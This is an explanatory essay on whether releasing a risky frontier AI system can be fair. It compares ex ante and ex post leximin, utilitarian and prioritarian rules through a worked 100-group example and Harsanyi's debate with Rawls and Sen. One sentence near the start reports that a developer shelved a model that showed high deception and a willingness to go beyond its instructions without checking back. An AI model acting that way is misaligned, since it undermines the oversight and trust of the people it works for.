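# Ex ante and ex post fairness in deploying risky frontier AI

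## The question and a worked example

A company that has trained a frontier AI system, meaning a general-purpose system close to the limit of what current AI can do, must decide whether to release it. A regulator may face the same decision about someone else's system. Release can benefit many people and still carry a tail risk, a small probability of very severe harm. People who agree on all the probabilities can disagree about whether such a release is fair. An ex ante judgement compares people's chances before the uncertainty is resolved, while an ex post judgement compares how people end up afterwards. The two can conflict because a policy can give everyone good chances and also make it certain that someone will end up badly off.

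Developers have recently decided both for and against releasing risky models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI rated this capability "Critical", its first such rating for a model, and prepared the model for release with stronger safeguards. Four weeks later the company decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for these decisions, forbids deploying a model above a certain level of dangerous capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized".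 An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, along with the power to fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover.

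There is much less agreement on how to weigh the risks than on who decides. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found broad agreement that a developer facing an unacceptable risk should add safeguards, halt the deployment or recall the model. It also found that developers' frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time and often omit any method for combining them, which leaves it unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should block the whole release. The paper discusses kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of privacy, but the same difficulty arises when weighing effects on different people. It is unclear whether a disaster for one group should outweigh a gain to everyone else, and whether it matters if anyone can identify that group in advance.

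### One release, three patterns of harm

Suppose a population consists of 100 equal-sized groups. If the AI is not released, every group has a well-being of 50. If it is released, a group that escapes harm rises to 60 and a group that suffers harm falls to 10. Everyone in a group has the same well-being, so each group can stand in for one person. The figures are invented, and holding back is perfectly safe in this example, though a real delay might not be.

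A state of the world is one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out. A prospect is a policy described by each person's well-being in each state of the world. A person's expected well-being is the sum of their well-being in each state multiplied by that state's probability (economists call this "expected utility"). *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) uses this setup and assumes that expected well-being correctly measures what is in a person's interest before the outcome is known. So if people have good reason to dread a small chance of ruin, the well-being assigned to ruin must already be low enough to reflect that.

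Holding back gives each group 50 in every state, for a total of 5,000. Release could go several ways.

In case A, exactly one group suffers the harm, and each group is equally likely to be the one. There are 100 possible states, each with a probability of 1%. Each group is at 60 in 99 of them and at 10 in the other, so its expected level is 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 10 = 59.5. But in every state one group is at 10, and the total is always 99 × 60 + 10 = 5,950.

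In case B, there is a 1% chance that the harm strikes every group and a 99% chance that it strikes none. Each group again expects 0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 10 = 59.5. The total is 6,000 if the harm does not strike and 1,000 if it does, so the expected total is 0.99 × 6,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 5,950. Each group's chances and the expected total are the same as in case A.

In case C, only one group is at risk, and everyone knows which. It falls to 10 with probability p, so it expects (1 − p) × 60 + p × 10 = 60 − 50p. That is more than 50 only if p is below 20%. At p = 1% the group expects 59.5, and at p = 30% it expects 45. The other 99 groups stay at 60 whatever happens, so the expected total is 6,000 − 50p, which is 5,999.5 at p = 1% and 5,985 at p = 30%.

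### What "worst-off first" can mean

The simplest worst-off-first rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst position is best. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous with *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which allows inequalities only where they improve the lot of the least well off. Leximin is maximin with ties broken by the second-worst position, then the third-worst, and so on. Case C shows the difference when p is exactly 20%. The group at risk then expects 50 with or without release, so maximin applied to expected well-being ranks the two options equally. Leximin favours release because the second-worst position is 60 with release and 50 without.

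The economist Kenneth Arrow raised an early objection to rules of this kind in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). Under maximin, any benefit to the worst-off person, however tiny, outweighs any loss to someone better off, unless the loss leaves them worse off than that person. A society would have to pay for medical procedures that keep a few people barely alive even if the cost reduced everybody else to poverty. Rawls had replied that such cases will not occur in practice, because the fortunes of the best-off and the worst-off rise together. Arrow thought this was obviously false, and added that if it were true, maximin and simple addition would recommend the same policies. In case A, fortunes do not rise together. Rawls also meant his principles for choosing social institutions, not for making individual decisions, so anyone who applies maximin to the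 release of an AI model is going further than he did.

Once there is risk, the phrase "worst position" becomes ambiguous, and three different rules result.

Ex ante leximin applies leximin to each person's expected well-being. It averages over the states first and looks for the worst-off person afterwards.

Ex post leximin reverses the order of the steps. It first ranks people within each state from worst-off to best-off. It then takes the expected well-being of each rank across states, even if different groups hold that rank in different states, and applies leximin to those figures.

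Worst-case maximin judges an option by the lowest well-being anyone has in any possible state, and ignores probabilities. Part of Rawls's case for maximin lends support to this version. As Arrow reconstructs it, Rawls argues that people choosing principles for a whole lifetime have reason to be very averse to risk, and that the probabilities are too ill defined to use. The statistician Abraham Wald had already proposed a maximin rule for decisions where the probabilities are ill defined.

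Averaging before finding the worst-off person can give a different result from averaging afterward, even with two people. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study where to put a shared facility when each person wants it close by. If two people live two units apart and a fair coin decides whose doorstep gets the facility, each has an equal chance of being 0 or 2 units away, so each has an expected distance of 1. The largest expected distance is therefore 1, but the expected largest distance is 2, because one of them is certain to be 2 units away. Barak and Talgam-Cohen note that the second figure can never be smaller than the first. Likewise, the expected well-being of whoever ends up worst off can never exceed the lowest expected well-being of any person, so ex post leximin is always at least as hard to satisfy in the 100-group example as ex ante leximin. Barak and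 Talgam-Cohen also stress that their ex post measure averages over outcomes rather than setting a standard that every outcome must meet. Ex post leximin also averages over outcomes, unlike worst-case maximin.

### The verdicts

Expected total well-being, the utilitarian measure, favours release in every case, since each total above exceeds 5,000.

Ex ante leximin accepts release if the lowest expected well-being of any group is above 50. This minimum is 59.5 in cases A and B, and 60 − 50p in case C. The rule therefore accepts release except in case C at p = 30%, where the known group's expected well-being is 45.

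Applying ex post leximin requires the expected well-being of the bottom rank. In case A, some group is at 10 in all 100 states, so the bottom rank's expected well-being is 10 and the rule rejects release. In case B, all groups have the same well-being in each state. The bottom rank is at 60 with probability 99% and at 10 with probability 1%, so its expected well-being is 59.5 and the rule accepts release. In case C, the bottom rank is at 60 if the known group escapes and at 10 if it does not, so its expected well-being is again 60 − 50p. This is 59.5 at p = 1%, where the rule accepts release, and 45 at p = 30%, where the rule rejects it.

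Worst-case maximin rejects every case because each contains a 10, and it would do so even if p were one in a billion.

| | Expected total | Ex ante leximin | Ex post leximin | Worst-case maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A: one group for certain, nobody knows which | Accept (5,950) | Accept (59.5) | Reject (10) | Reject (10) |
| B: all groups together, 1% chance | Accept (5,950) | Accept (59.5) | Accept (59.5) | Reject (10) |
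| C: one known group, p = 1% | Accept (5,999.5) | Accept (59.5) | Accept (59.5) | Reject (10) |
| C: one known group, p = 30% | Accept (5,985) | Reject (45) | Reject (45) | Reject (10) |

The two leximin rules disagree only in case A. Ex post leximin forbids a release that is certain to harm someone, though nobody can say whom, but permits one that imposes a small risk on an identifiable group. This may be surprising, since a rule about the worst-off sounds as if it would protect exposed minorities.

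Let q be the probability that the harm falls on at least one group, and let r be the largest risk that any single group runs. With these numbers, the bottom rank's expected value is always 60 − 50q, so ex post leximin rejects release whenever q is above 20%. The worst-placed group's expected value is 60 − 50r, so ex ante leximin rejects release whenever r is above 20%. In cases B and C, q and r are equal, so the two rules agree. In case A, r is 1% and q is 100%, so only ex post leximin rejects release.

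How far q rises above r depends on how the losses are correlated. Suppose that each of the 100 groups runs an independent 1% risk. Every group still expects 59.5, but the probability that at least one suffers harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The expected value for the bottom rank is then about 28, and ex post leximin rejects release. With 22 groups running the same independent risk, the rule would accept release, and with 23 it would reject it, although no group's chances have changed. This has some relevance to products with very many users. If 100 million people each ran an independent one-in-a-million risk, the expected number of victims would be 100, and the chance of no victims would be negligible.

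Fleurbaey gives a condition under which the two leximin rules must agree. A prospect involves "no reranking" if no two people swap places between states. Cases B and C meet this condition, since the groups are always level in case B, and the known group is always level with the others or below them in case C. Each rank can then belong to the same group in every state, so the expected well-being of a rank is the expected well-being of a group, and both rules compare the same numbers. Case A does not meet the condition, because any two groups swap places, each being below the other in the state where it is the victim.

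The cases also differ in what a decision-maker knows. Fleurbaey compares a coin toss that gives one person 4 and the other 0 with a toss that gives both of them 4 or both of them 0. Before the coin lands, the final distribution is known in the first toss, though not who will get which amount, while in the second the distribution is unknown. Case A resembles the first toss because whoever approves the release already knows that it will leave 99 groups at 60 and one at 10.

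Concern for the worst-off leads to a veto in case A only if the worst-off position gets absolute or nearly absolute priority. Inequality aversion, the willingness to accept a lower total of well-being for a more equal distribution, comes in degrees. So does prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A mild prioritarian might add up the square roots of everyone's well-being, which makes each further unit of a person's well-being count for less. In case A that sum is about 770 in every state with release and about 707 without it, so the mild prioritarian would release the system.

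### What the veto puts in conflict

Two attractive principles can conflict in case A. Ex ante Pareto is the principle that an option is better if it gives everyone higher expected well-being. It favours release, which raises each group's expected well-being from 50 to 59.5. Dominance is the principle that an option is better if its outcome is better in every possible state. Which option it favours depends on how outcomes are ranked. Leximin ranks 100 groups at 50 above 99 groups at 60 and one at 10. On that ranking, holding back has the better outcome in all 100 states, so dominance favours it.

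Ex ante leximin satisfies ex ante Pareto but violates dominance, and ex post leximin does the reverse. Adding up well-being satisfies both, because 5,950 exceeds 5,000 in every state, but it does so by ignoring how well-being is distributed. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows that the conflict is general. The open question is whether the veto in case A is wrong. Before the release, every group would choose to go ahead given its own chances, but afterwards one group has lost 40 so that each of the others could gain 10.

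## Harsanyi's argument against worst-off-first rules

Harsanyi defended utilitarianism in several ways over more than twenty years, and later writers often treat his arguments as one. In a 1953 note, he considered what social arrangement a person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. In 1955 he proved a theorem about how a society should rank risky options, and this theorem is the result that bears on case A. In 1975 he published two papers, one attacking Rawls and the other defending the theorem against the economists Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen. The best-known example in the attack on Rawls, a choice between two jobs, does not count against either leximin rule.

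### The aggregation theorem

The theorem in Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955) shows that, under two assumptions, the value of a social outcome is a weighted sum of the utilities of the people in it. The first assumption is that rankings of prospects obey expected-utility theory, whether they rank what is good for one person or what is good overall. The second is ex ante Pareto. Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* quotes Harsanyi's description of the theorem's philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial".

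Expected-utility theory rests on four axioms. Completeness requires that any two prospects can be compared. Transitivity requires that if X is no worse than Y, and Y is no worse than Z, then X is no worse than Z. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of some other prospect into two options does not change which is better. Continuity requires that, given a good, a middling and a bad prospect, some gamble between the good and the bad one is better than the middling one, and some other gamble between them is worse. This means that a small enough risk of the bad prospect is worth taking for the good one, however bad the bad one is. If a ranking meets all four axioms, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the better prospect is always the one with the higher expected utility.

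The theorem requires a slightly fuller form of ex ante Pareto than before. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, prove the result for two people, Ann and Bob, with little more than arithmetic. Ann's worst possible outcome has a utility of 0 and her best has a utility of 1. An outcome in between has utility *a* if getting it for certain is as good for her as a gamble that gives her the best outcome with probability *a* and the worst otherwise. Bob's scale works the same way. On the social scale, 0 means both have their worst outcome and 1 means both have their best.

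Now suppose Ann gets a middling outcome with utility *a* and Bob gets one with utility *b*. Let *x* be the social value of this combination. We can find *x* in three steps.

1. Compare two ways of tossing a fair coin. In a joint toss, heads gives both people their middling outcomes and tails gives both their worst. In a split toss, heads gives Ann her middling outcome and Bob his worst, and tails does the opposite. Either way, each person has a 50% chance of the middling outcome and a 50% chance of the worst. The tosses are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, so by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall.

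2. The social ranking also follows expected utility, so the joint toss is worth half of *x* plus half of 0. The split toss is worth half the value of Ann alone having her middling outcome, plus half the value of Bob alone having his. Since the tosses are equally good, *x* is the sum of those two values.

3. When only Ann's outcome varies and Bob stays at his worst, ex ante Pareto makes the social ranking follow what is good for Ann. Her middling outcome is as good for her as a probability *a* of her best, so its social value is *a* times the value of her having her best while Bob has his worst. Call that value Ann's weight. The same reasoning gives *b* times Bob's weight.

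So *x* equals Ann's weight times *a* plus Bob's weight times *b*, and the argument extends to any number of people. The weights may still differ. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, which says that it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, and this puts everyone on the same scale with the same weight. They also note that Harsanyi's proof requires an assumption he did not state until 1992, that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. They consider this harmless, since an ethical theory can cover cases that never arise in practice, and other proofs do not require it.

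The argument excludes concern for equality in step 1. The joint toss may leave both people at their worst, while the split toss always leaves exactly one of them there. Somebody who cares about how well-being is distributed might prefer either toss, but ex ante Pareto requires indifference because each person's chances are the same in both. Cases A and B likewise give every group a 1% risk and differ only in how the losses are correlated. Anyone who accepts the theorem's assumptions must therefore be indifferent between A and B, whereas ex post leximin rejects A and accepts B.

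### A contradiction with two people

A smaller example shows the same conflict without the full theorem. Suppose a planner dislikes inequality and would rather give Ann and Bob 1.9 each than give one of them 4 and the other 0, whoever gets the 4. The planner could instead toss a fair coin to decide who gets the 4.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, with the coin | 4 | 0 | 2 |
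| Bob, with the coin | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Each person, without the coin | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Both people expect more from the coin than from the certain 1.9, so ex ante Pareto ranks the coin higher. But the planner prefers (1.9, 1.9) to both (4, 0), the outcome if the coin lands heads, and (0, 4), the outcome if it lands tails, so dominance ranks the certain 1.9 higher. A planner who accepts both principles would have to rank each option above the other.

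The contradiction arises even for someone who only slightly dislikes inequality. They may prefer (4, 0) to (1.9, 1.9), but they will still accept some small loss for the sake of equality, so the same contradiction arises with a number close enough to 2, such as 1.99 or 1.999.

The mild prioritarian who adds up square roots of well-being approved the release in case A, but this view can also violate ex ante Pareto, as an example from Mongin and Pivato shows. One option gives 9 to one person and 81 to the other, and a second gives 25 and 64. In both, a coin decides who gets which amount. However the coin lands, the square roots add up to 12 in the first option and 13 in the second, so the mild prioritarian prefers the second. Yet each person's expected well-being is 45 in the first option and only 44.5 in the second. Mongin and Pivato cite 1981 work by the economist Roger Myerson for the observation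 that concern for equal outcomes can violate ex ante Pareto. The problem therefore affects every inequality-averse ranking of outcomes, even those far milder than leximin, if the planner also accepts dominance.

### The attack on Rawls

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) begins with a person in New York who receives two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which has a tiny chance of crashing. Someone who judges options by their worst possible result must stay in New York, because a poor job is better than death, however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that such a person could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

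The underlying objection is that maximin breaks the continuity axiom. It makes a decision depend wholly on a possible disaster, however unlikely. This is a strong objection to worst-case maximin, which ignores probabilities.

The two leximin rules withstand Harsanyi's argument. When only one person is involved, that person is always the worst-off, so both rules reduce to comparing expected well-being. If the New York job is worth 50, the Chicago job 90 and death 0, a one-in-a-million risk of a crash lowers the expected well-being of the Chicago option only to 89.99991, so both rules favor flying to Chicago. Their verdicts on case C also depend on how likely the harm is.

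A defender of Rawls could reply that some losses are so bad that no ordinary gain justifies any risk of them. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, sees this issue as the central disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls, and argues that rejecting continuity in this way is the most natural Rawlsian response. But Daskal concludes that the response does not save the difference principle, Rawls's requirement that inequalities benefit the least well off, although it might support part of what Rawls says about basic liberties. People do accept tiny risks to things they value greatly in exchange for small comforts. Daskal's example is taking a painkiller for a headache despite a very slim risk that it will disrupt a central project in one's life.

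Leximin is discontinuous in comparisons between people, because no benefit to the better-off, however large, can make up for a small loss to the worst-off. Harsanyi attacks this with examples that involve no gamble. In one example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic to treat only one of them. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi takes the difference principle to favour B, as the less fortunate patient, and thinks common sense favours A.

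The example is weaker than it looks. Leximin favours B only if an untreated B would be worse off than an untreated A. Both would die of pneumonia without the drug, so the comparison depends on the lives they have already led. If those lives were equally good, the worst position is the same whoever gets the drug, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of A, who gains more.

Another of Harsanyi's examples avoids this difficulty. A society can spend its leftover resources either on teaching higher mathematics to a person with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or on training a person with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie shoelaces. The disabled person is worse off either way, so the difference principle requires spending the resources on them, however small the benefit. Like Arrow's example of costly medical care, this counts against giving the worst-off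 absolute priority, but not against giving them extra weight.

### An equal chance of being anyone

Rawls derived the difference principle from the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose the principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Harsanyi had used a similar idea in 1953, and he argues in the 1975 paper that Rawls combined it with the wrong decision rule. In Harsanyi's version, the chooser has a 1/n probability of occupying each of the n positions in society and maximises expected utility, and so always picks the arrangement with the highest average utility.

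With the 100 groups, this chooser would approve release in cases A and B, where the average is 59.5 with release and 50 without it. The chooser would also approve release in case C at p = 30%, where the average with release is 59.85. The group whose prospects get worse is only one of the hundred the chooser might belong to.

Rawls objected to using probabilities that have no basis in evidence. Harsanyi replied that nobody can avoid them. A person who follows maximin in the original position acts as if they were certain, or nearly certain, to be the worst-off member of society, and Harsanyi saw no justification for such a high probability.

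The equal-chance version also has problems, because a chooser who might be anyone must imagine having each person's preferences. Mongin and Pivato doubt that this is always possible, since Alice can take on some of the relevant features of Cleopatra or Shakespeare but presumably not all. The philosopher Lara Buchak has used a version of the equal-chance assumption to defend a form of utilitarianism that gives people different weights according to how well off they are relative to others, but Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that this version is untenable.

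### Rawls's reply about scope

Rawls replied to Harsanyi's examples in 1974, before they were published. He wrote that maximin does not apply to small-scale situations such as how a doctor should treat patients, and called it "a macro not a micro principle". In a postscript, Harsanyi calls this defence "singularly inept". The antibiotic case is easy to enlarge into a health system's choice between giving priority to the patients who would benefit most and giving it to the most hopelessly ill. In any large country, that choice would affect several hundred thousand people. Harsanyi asks whether different moral principles are supposed to apply above some number of people.

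This answers Rawls's wording better than it answers his theory. The difference principle governs the basic institutions of a society, such as its system of property and taxation, and a single decision is not a basic institution even if it affects many people. Daskal also notes that Rawls later clarified that he did not recommend maximin for deliberation in general. But if the difference principle does not cover single choices, nobody can use it to argue for or against a company's release of a particular AI model. Anyone who applies leximin to that decision needs a separate argument for doing so, and cannot answer Harsanyi by appealing to scope.

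### Whether society should follow the same axioms

Harsanyi's second 1975 paper, on nonlinear social welfare functions, defended the theorem itself against an objection Diamond had made in 1967. Diamond argued that tossing a coin for a benefit can be fairer than giving it to one person outright, even though the expected total is the same. On this view, individuals may follow expected-utility theory while society has reason not to.

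Harsanyi replied that people who act on behalf of others should follow, if anything, higher standards of rationality than they follow in their own affairs. Sen quotes this in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* and accepts that it may well be right. For Sen, the disagreement is over whether the independence axiom is a higher standard than a rule that takes account of how a benefit is allocated. Harsanyi's appeal to higher standards cannot settle that question.

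Another reply appeals to what Mongin and Pivato report as the "great lottery of life". Before any coin is tossed, chance has decided who will be Ann and who will be Bob. Harsanyi argued that once we count that earlier lottery, both people have had a chance of the benefit even if it goes to Ann without a coin toss, so there is no reason to toss the coin. The argument would make it pointless to share any risk fairly, since every known victim of a policy could equally have been born as someone else. Mongin and Pivato mention resisting it by denying that lotteries over who a person will be must obey the same axioms as lotteries over what happens to them.

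In the same paper, Harsanyi argued that anyone who finds the additive rule insufficiently egalitarian should reject his individualism axiom, meaning the Pareto assumption, and keep the rationality axioms. He warned that this would often put egalitarian considerations ahead of humanitarian ones. In case A, it would mean accepting a veto that lowers every group's expected well-being by 9.5 units. The objection that a worst-off-first rule can block a gamble from which everyone expects to gain should therefore be attributed to the theorem and this defence of it, because none of the examples in the attack on Rawls involves a gamble shared among several people.

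Harsanyi held to his position in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (Harsanyi 1978), arguing that the rationality axioms are "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions.

### Whether the utilities measure well-being

In his other objection, Sen grants every assumption of the theorem but questions what it establishes. The theorem's utilities are numbers constructed from rankings of gambles, and they need not measure how well off people are.

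Sen illustrates this with an imagined conversation about two states of society. In state x, two people have well-being of 5 and 2, and in state y they have 10 and 0. The total is higher in y, but one of the speakers prefers x because it is less unequal. This speaker also ranks gambles, and obeys all the expected-utility axioms in doing so. The utilities that represent the ranking are 7 and 4 in state x, and 10 and 0 in state y, so they add up to 11 for x and 10 for y. The speaker maximises a sum of utilities, as the theorem requires, and is still averse to inequality in well-being.

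Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that this way out ties priority for the worse off to individual risk aversion. If utility rises more and more slowly as well-being increases, the sum of utilities gives priority to the worse off, which is prioritarianism. But the same utilities determine what is good for each individual under risk, so individuals must be risk-averse about their own well-being to exactly the same degree. If utility is the square root of well-being, for instance, the coin toss for 4 gives each person an expected utility of 1, while a certain 1.9 gives about 1.38. The gamble is then no longer good for anybody, so the planner's preference for equality causes no contradiction.

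Sen's objection blocks the step from the theorem to utilitarianism and changes which gambles count as good for everyone, but it does not justify vetoing a gamble that is good for everyone. In case A, each group has a 99% chance of rising from 50 to 60 and a 1% chance of falling to 10. Release would be bad for a group only if the fall mattered more than 99 times as much as the rise. In that case, release would also lower the sum of utilities, so the theorem would recommend holding back. If utility is the square root of each level, the fall matters only about six times as much, so release is good for every group.

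The 100-group example also follows Fleurbaey in assuming that expected well-being correctly measures a person's interests. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis, and it is the extra premise that would turn Harsanyi's theorem into an argument for utilitarianism. They note that it seems implausible at first, because it implies that a moderately good life is no better than an even chance of doubling its well-being or losing all of it. The hypothesis is much easier to accept if the scale used to measure well-being already reflects how much people dread ruin.

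*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, by Greaves, uses a similar thought to defend Harsanyi. Greaves argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity, so there was no independent measure that Harsanyi could have confused with utility. On this account, Harsanyi proposed one way of making the term precise and then showed that utilitarianism is true on that reading. If Greaves is right, much of the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians about the theorem is about words. The conflict over case A remains, however, because ex post leximin still forbids a release that would make every group better off ex ante.

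### Accepting ex ante Pareto without utilitarianism

Someone may reject ex post leximin because it blocks a release from which everyone expects to gain. That objection relies only on ex ante Pareto, which does not rank options when people's interests conflict. They conflict in case C at p = 30%, where the known group loses in expectation while the other 99 groups gain. Under utilitarianism, the release is better, and would be even at p = 100%, when the known group is certain to fall to 10, because the total would still be 5,950.

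A person can accept the Pareto objection and still refuse this trade by adopting ex ante leximin, which approves case A and rejects case C at p = 30%. One intermediate rule takes the square root of each group's expected well-being and adds the results. It satisfies ex ante Pareto and gives some priority to groups with poor prospects, but it would still approve case C at p = 30%, by about 774 to 707. Protecting one group in a hundred therefore requires a much stronger priority.

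Harsanyi excludes all these rules by applying expected-utility theory to society. The consequences are clearest when ex ante Pareto is combined with dominance and impartiality. Suppose an outcome with one group at 10 and 99 groups at 60 is worse than one with every group at 50. By impartiality, it is worse whichever group is at 10. Releasing the system in case A produces this pattern in every state, so by dominance releasing is worse than holding back. But ex ante Pareto implies that releasing is better. The supposition must therefore be false, so releasing a system that is certain to ruin one known group cannot be worse than holding it back.

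Anyone who wants to approve case A and also protect a known group from certain ruin must give up dominance or impartiality. Giving up dominance means accepting that the value of a release can depend on people's chances beforehand as well as on what happens to them.

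## The view that fairness concerns people's chances

Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to a prize that cannot be divided. A government could give it to Ann or toss a fair coin for it. Either way, whoever gets it will have a well-being of 4 and the other will have 0. The economist Peter Diamond used a choice like this in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's aggregation theorem.

The theorem's independence axiom implies that the coin toss is no better than giving Ann the prize. An impartial society is indifferent between Ann having the prize and Bob having it. Independence then implies that a lottery giving Ann a 50% chance of the prize is equally good whether the other 50% goes to Ann or to Bob. If it goes to Ann, she is certain to get the prize, and if it goes to Bob, the lottery is the coin toss.

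Bob seems to have a complaint if Ann gets the prize outright, but not if he loses a fair toss. Expected well-being captures this difference, because it is 4 for Ann and 0 for Bob without the toss and 2 for each with it. Ex ante egalitarianism applies inequality aversion to these expected levels instead of to final outcomes. There is still something to be said for indifference between the two options, since exactly one person gets the prize either way.

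Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe the case of Holmes, a seaman who helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. Drawing lots also limits corruption and prejudice, as Epstein and Segal point out, so the appeal of lotteries may not come entirely from equal chances.

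### Keeping ex ante Pareto

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defends ex ante Pareto by appealing to each person's "prudential viewpoint", which considers only that person's well-being. If a policy is better from every such viewpoint, it is hard to say on whose behalf anyone could object. In case A, even the group that ends up as the victim would decline the protection of a veto if it judged by its own chances.

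Giving extra weight to low final outcomes can wrongly lead a parent to act against a child's expected interests. In *Equality versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve describe a parent choosing between a job in the city and one in the suburbs. The daughter, Cathy, has a 50% chance of developing a disability. In the city her well-being would be 60 if healthy and 39 if disabled, an expected level of 49.5. In the suburbs the figures are 70 and 30, an expected level of 50. The suburbs are therefore better for Cathy in expectation, and nobody else's well-being is at stake. Yet a prioritarian who averages the square roots of her final levels gets about 7.00 for the city and 6.92 for the suburbs, and so chooses the city.

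If the same numbers belonged to two children, one healthy and one disabled, choosing the city would be easier to defend, because otherwise the disabled child would lose so that the healthy child could gain. Ex ante prioritarianism reflects this distinction. It adds up each person's expected well-being after giving extra weight to low expectations. One version is the rule from the previous section, which adds the square roots of expected well-being.

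Cathy's case does not count against ex post leximin, because that rule also follows expected well-being when only one person is involved. Otsuka and Voorhoeve do not endorse the ex ante rule either. They object to every form of prioritarianism they consider under risk and prefer a form of egalitarianism.

Ex ante leximin gives the worst-off the strongest protection that ex ante Pareto allows. It never rules out a release that raises everyone's expected well-being, because such a release also raises the lowest expected well-being. Whoever is worst off in expectation with the release would be even worse off in expectation without it.

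The rule still protects the known group in case C at p = 30%, even though the other 99 groups would each gain 10. This protection depends on the group having the lowest expectation. If the group had started at 80 and release lowered its expectation to 70 while raising everyone else's from 50 to 60, ex ante leximin would favor release.

Arrow's objection to absolute priority also applies when the priority is based on expectations. At p = 21%, the known group's expectation is 49.5, and absolute priority implies that its expected loss of half a unit outweighs the gains of all the others.

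### Epstein and Segal's formula

Epstein and Segal looked for a rule that satisfies ex ante Pareto and ranks the coin toss higher in Diamond's example. They assume that individuals obey expected-utility theory, but for society they replace the independence axiom with two others. Under mixture symmetry, if two options are equally good, a lottery giving one of them a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3 is as good as a lottery with those probabilities swapped. Under randomisation preference, if two options are equally good for society but some people prefer one and some the other, tossing a fair coin between them is better than either.

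Together with continuity and ex ante Pareto, these axioms imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities u₁, …, uₙ:

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ

The a's and b's are constants that express further ethical judgements. The function must rise whenever anyone's expected utility rises, and it must favour an even mixture of two equally good but different distributions. One version that treats everyone alike, for positive utilities, is:

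W = λ Σᵢ uᵢ² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢuⱼ, with λ at least 0 and less than 1

W ranks options by the square of people's average expected utility minus K times the variance of their expected utilities, where K = (1 − λ)/(n + λ − 1). As λ approaches 1, K approaches 0 and the rule approaches utilitarianism. With two people and λ = 0, W is twice the product of their expected utilities, so giving Ann the prize scores 2 × 4 × 0 = 0 and the coin toss scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

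The formula gives much less protection than ex ante leximin when the population is large. With 100 groups, K is at most 1/99. In case C at p = 30%, release gives an average of 59.85 and a variance of about 2.2, so the penalty for inequality is only about 0.02. The square of the average, meanwhile, rises from 2,500 to about 3,582. Even if the known group were certain to fall to 10, the penalty would be only 0.25, and release would still score higher than not releasing. A preference for fair lotteries is therefore compatible with sacrificing one known group for the benefit of the others.

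### How far the two aims diverge

Barak and Talgam-Cohen measured the difference between equalising chances and equalising outcomes when choosing a site for a shared facility. People report where they live, and a method, possibly a random one, chooses the site. Nobody should be able to shorten their own expected distance to the site by lying. Barak and Talgam-Cohen divide each method's cost by the lowest cost achievable if everyone's address were known, and take the highest ratio over all possible arrangements of people. A ratio of 1 is perfect, and always building at one particular person's reported address guarantees a ratio of at most 2.

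| Where people live | Best ratio for the largest expected distance | Best ratio for the expected largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| On a line | 1 | 1.5 |
| On a plane | Between 1.09 and 1.598 | Between 1.605 and 2 |
| In a space of very many dimensions | Close to 2 | Close to 2 |

On a line, the perfect method for the first aim is to toss a coin between the leftmost and rightmost addresses. Everyone's expected distance is then half the distance between those two points. But whichever end is chosen, the person at the other end is the full distance away, so the coin toss has a ratio of 2 for the second aim. A lottery that is ideal for people's chances can therefore have a guarantee on outcomes no better than that of building at one person's address.

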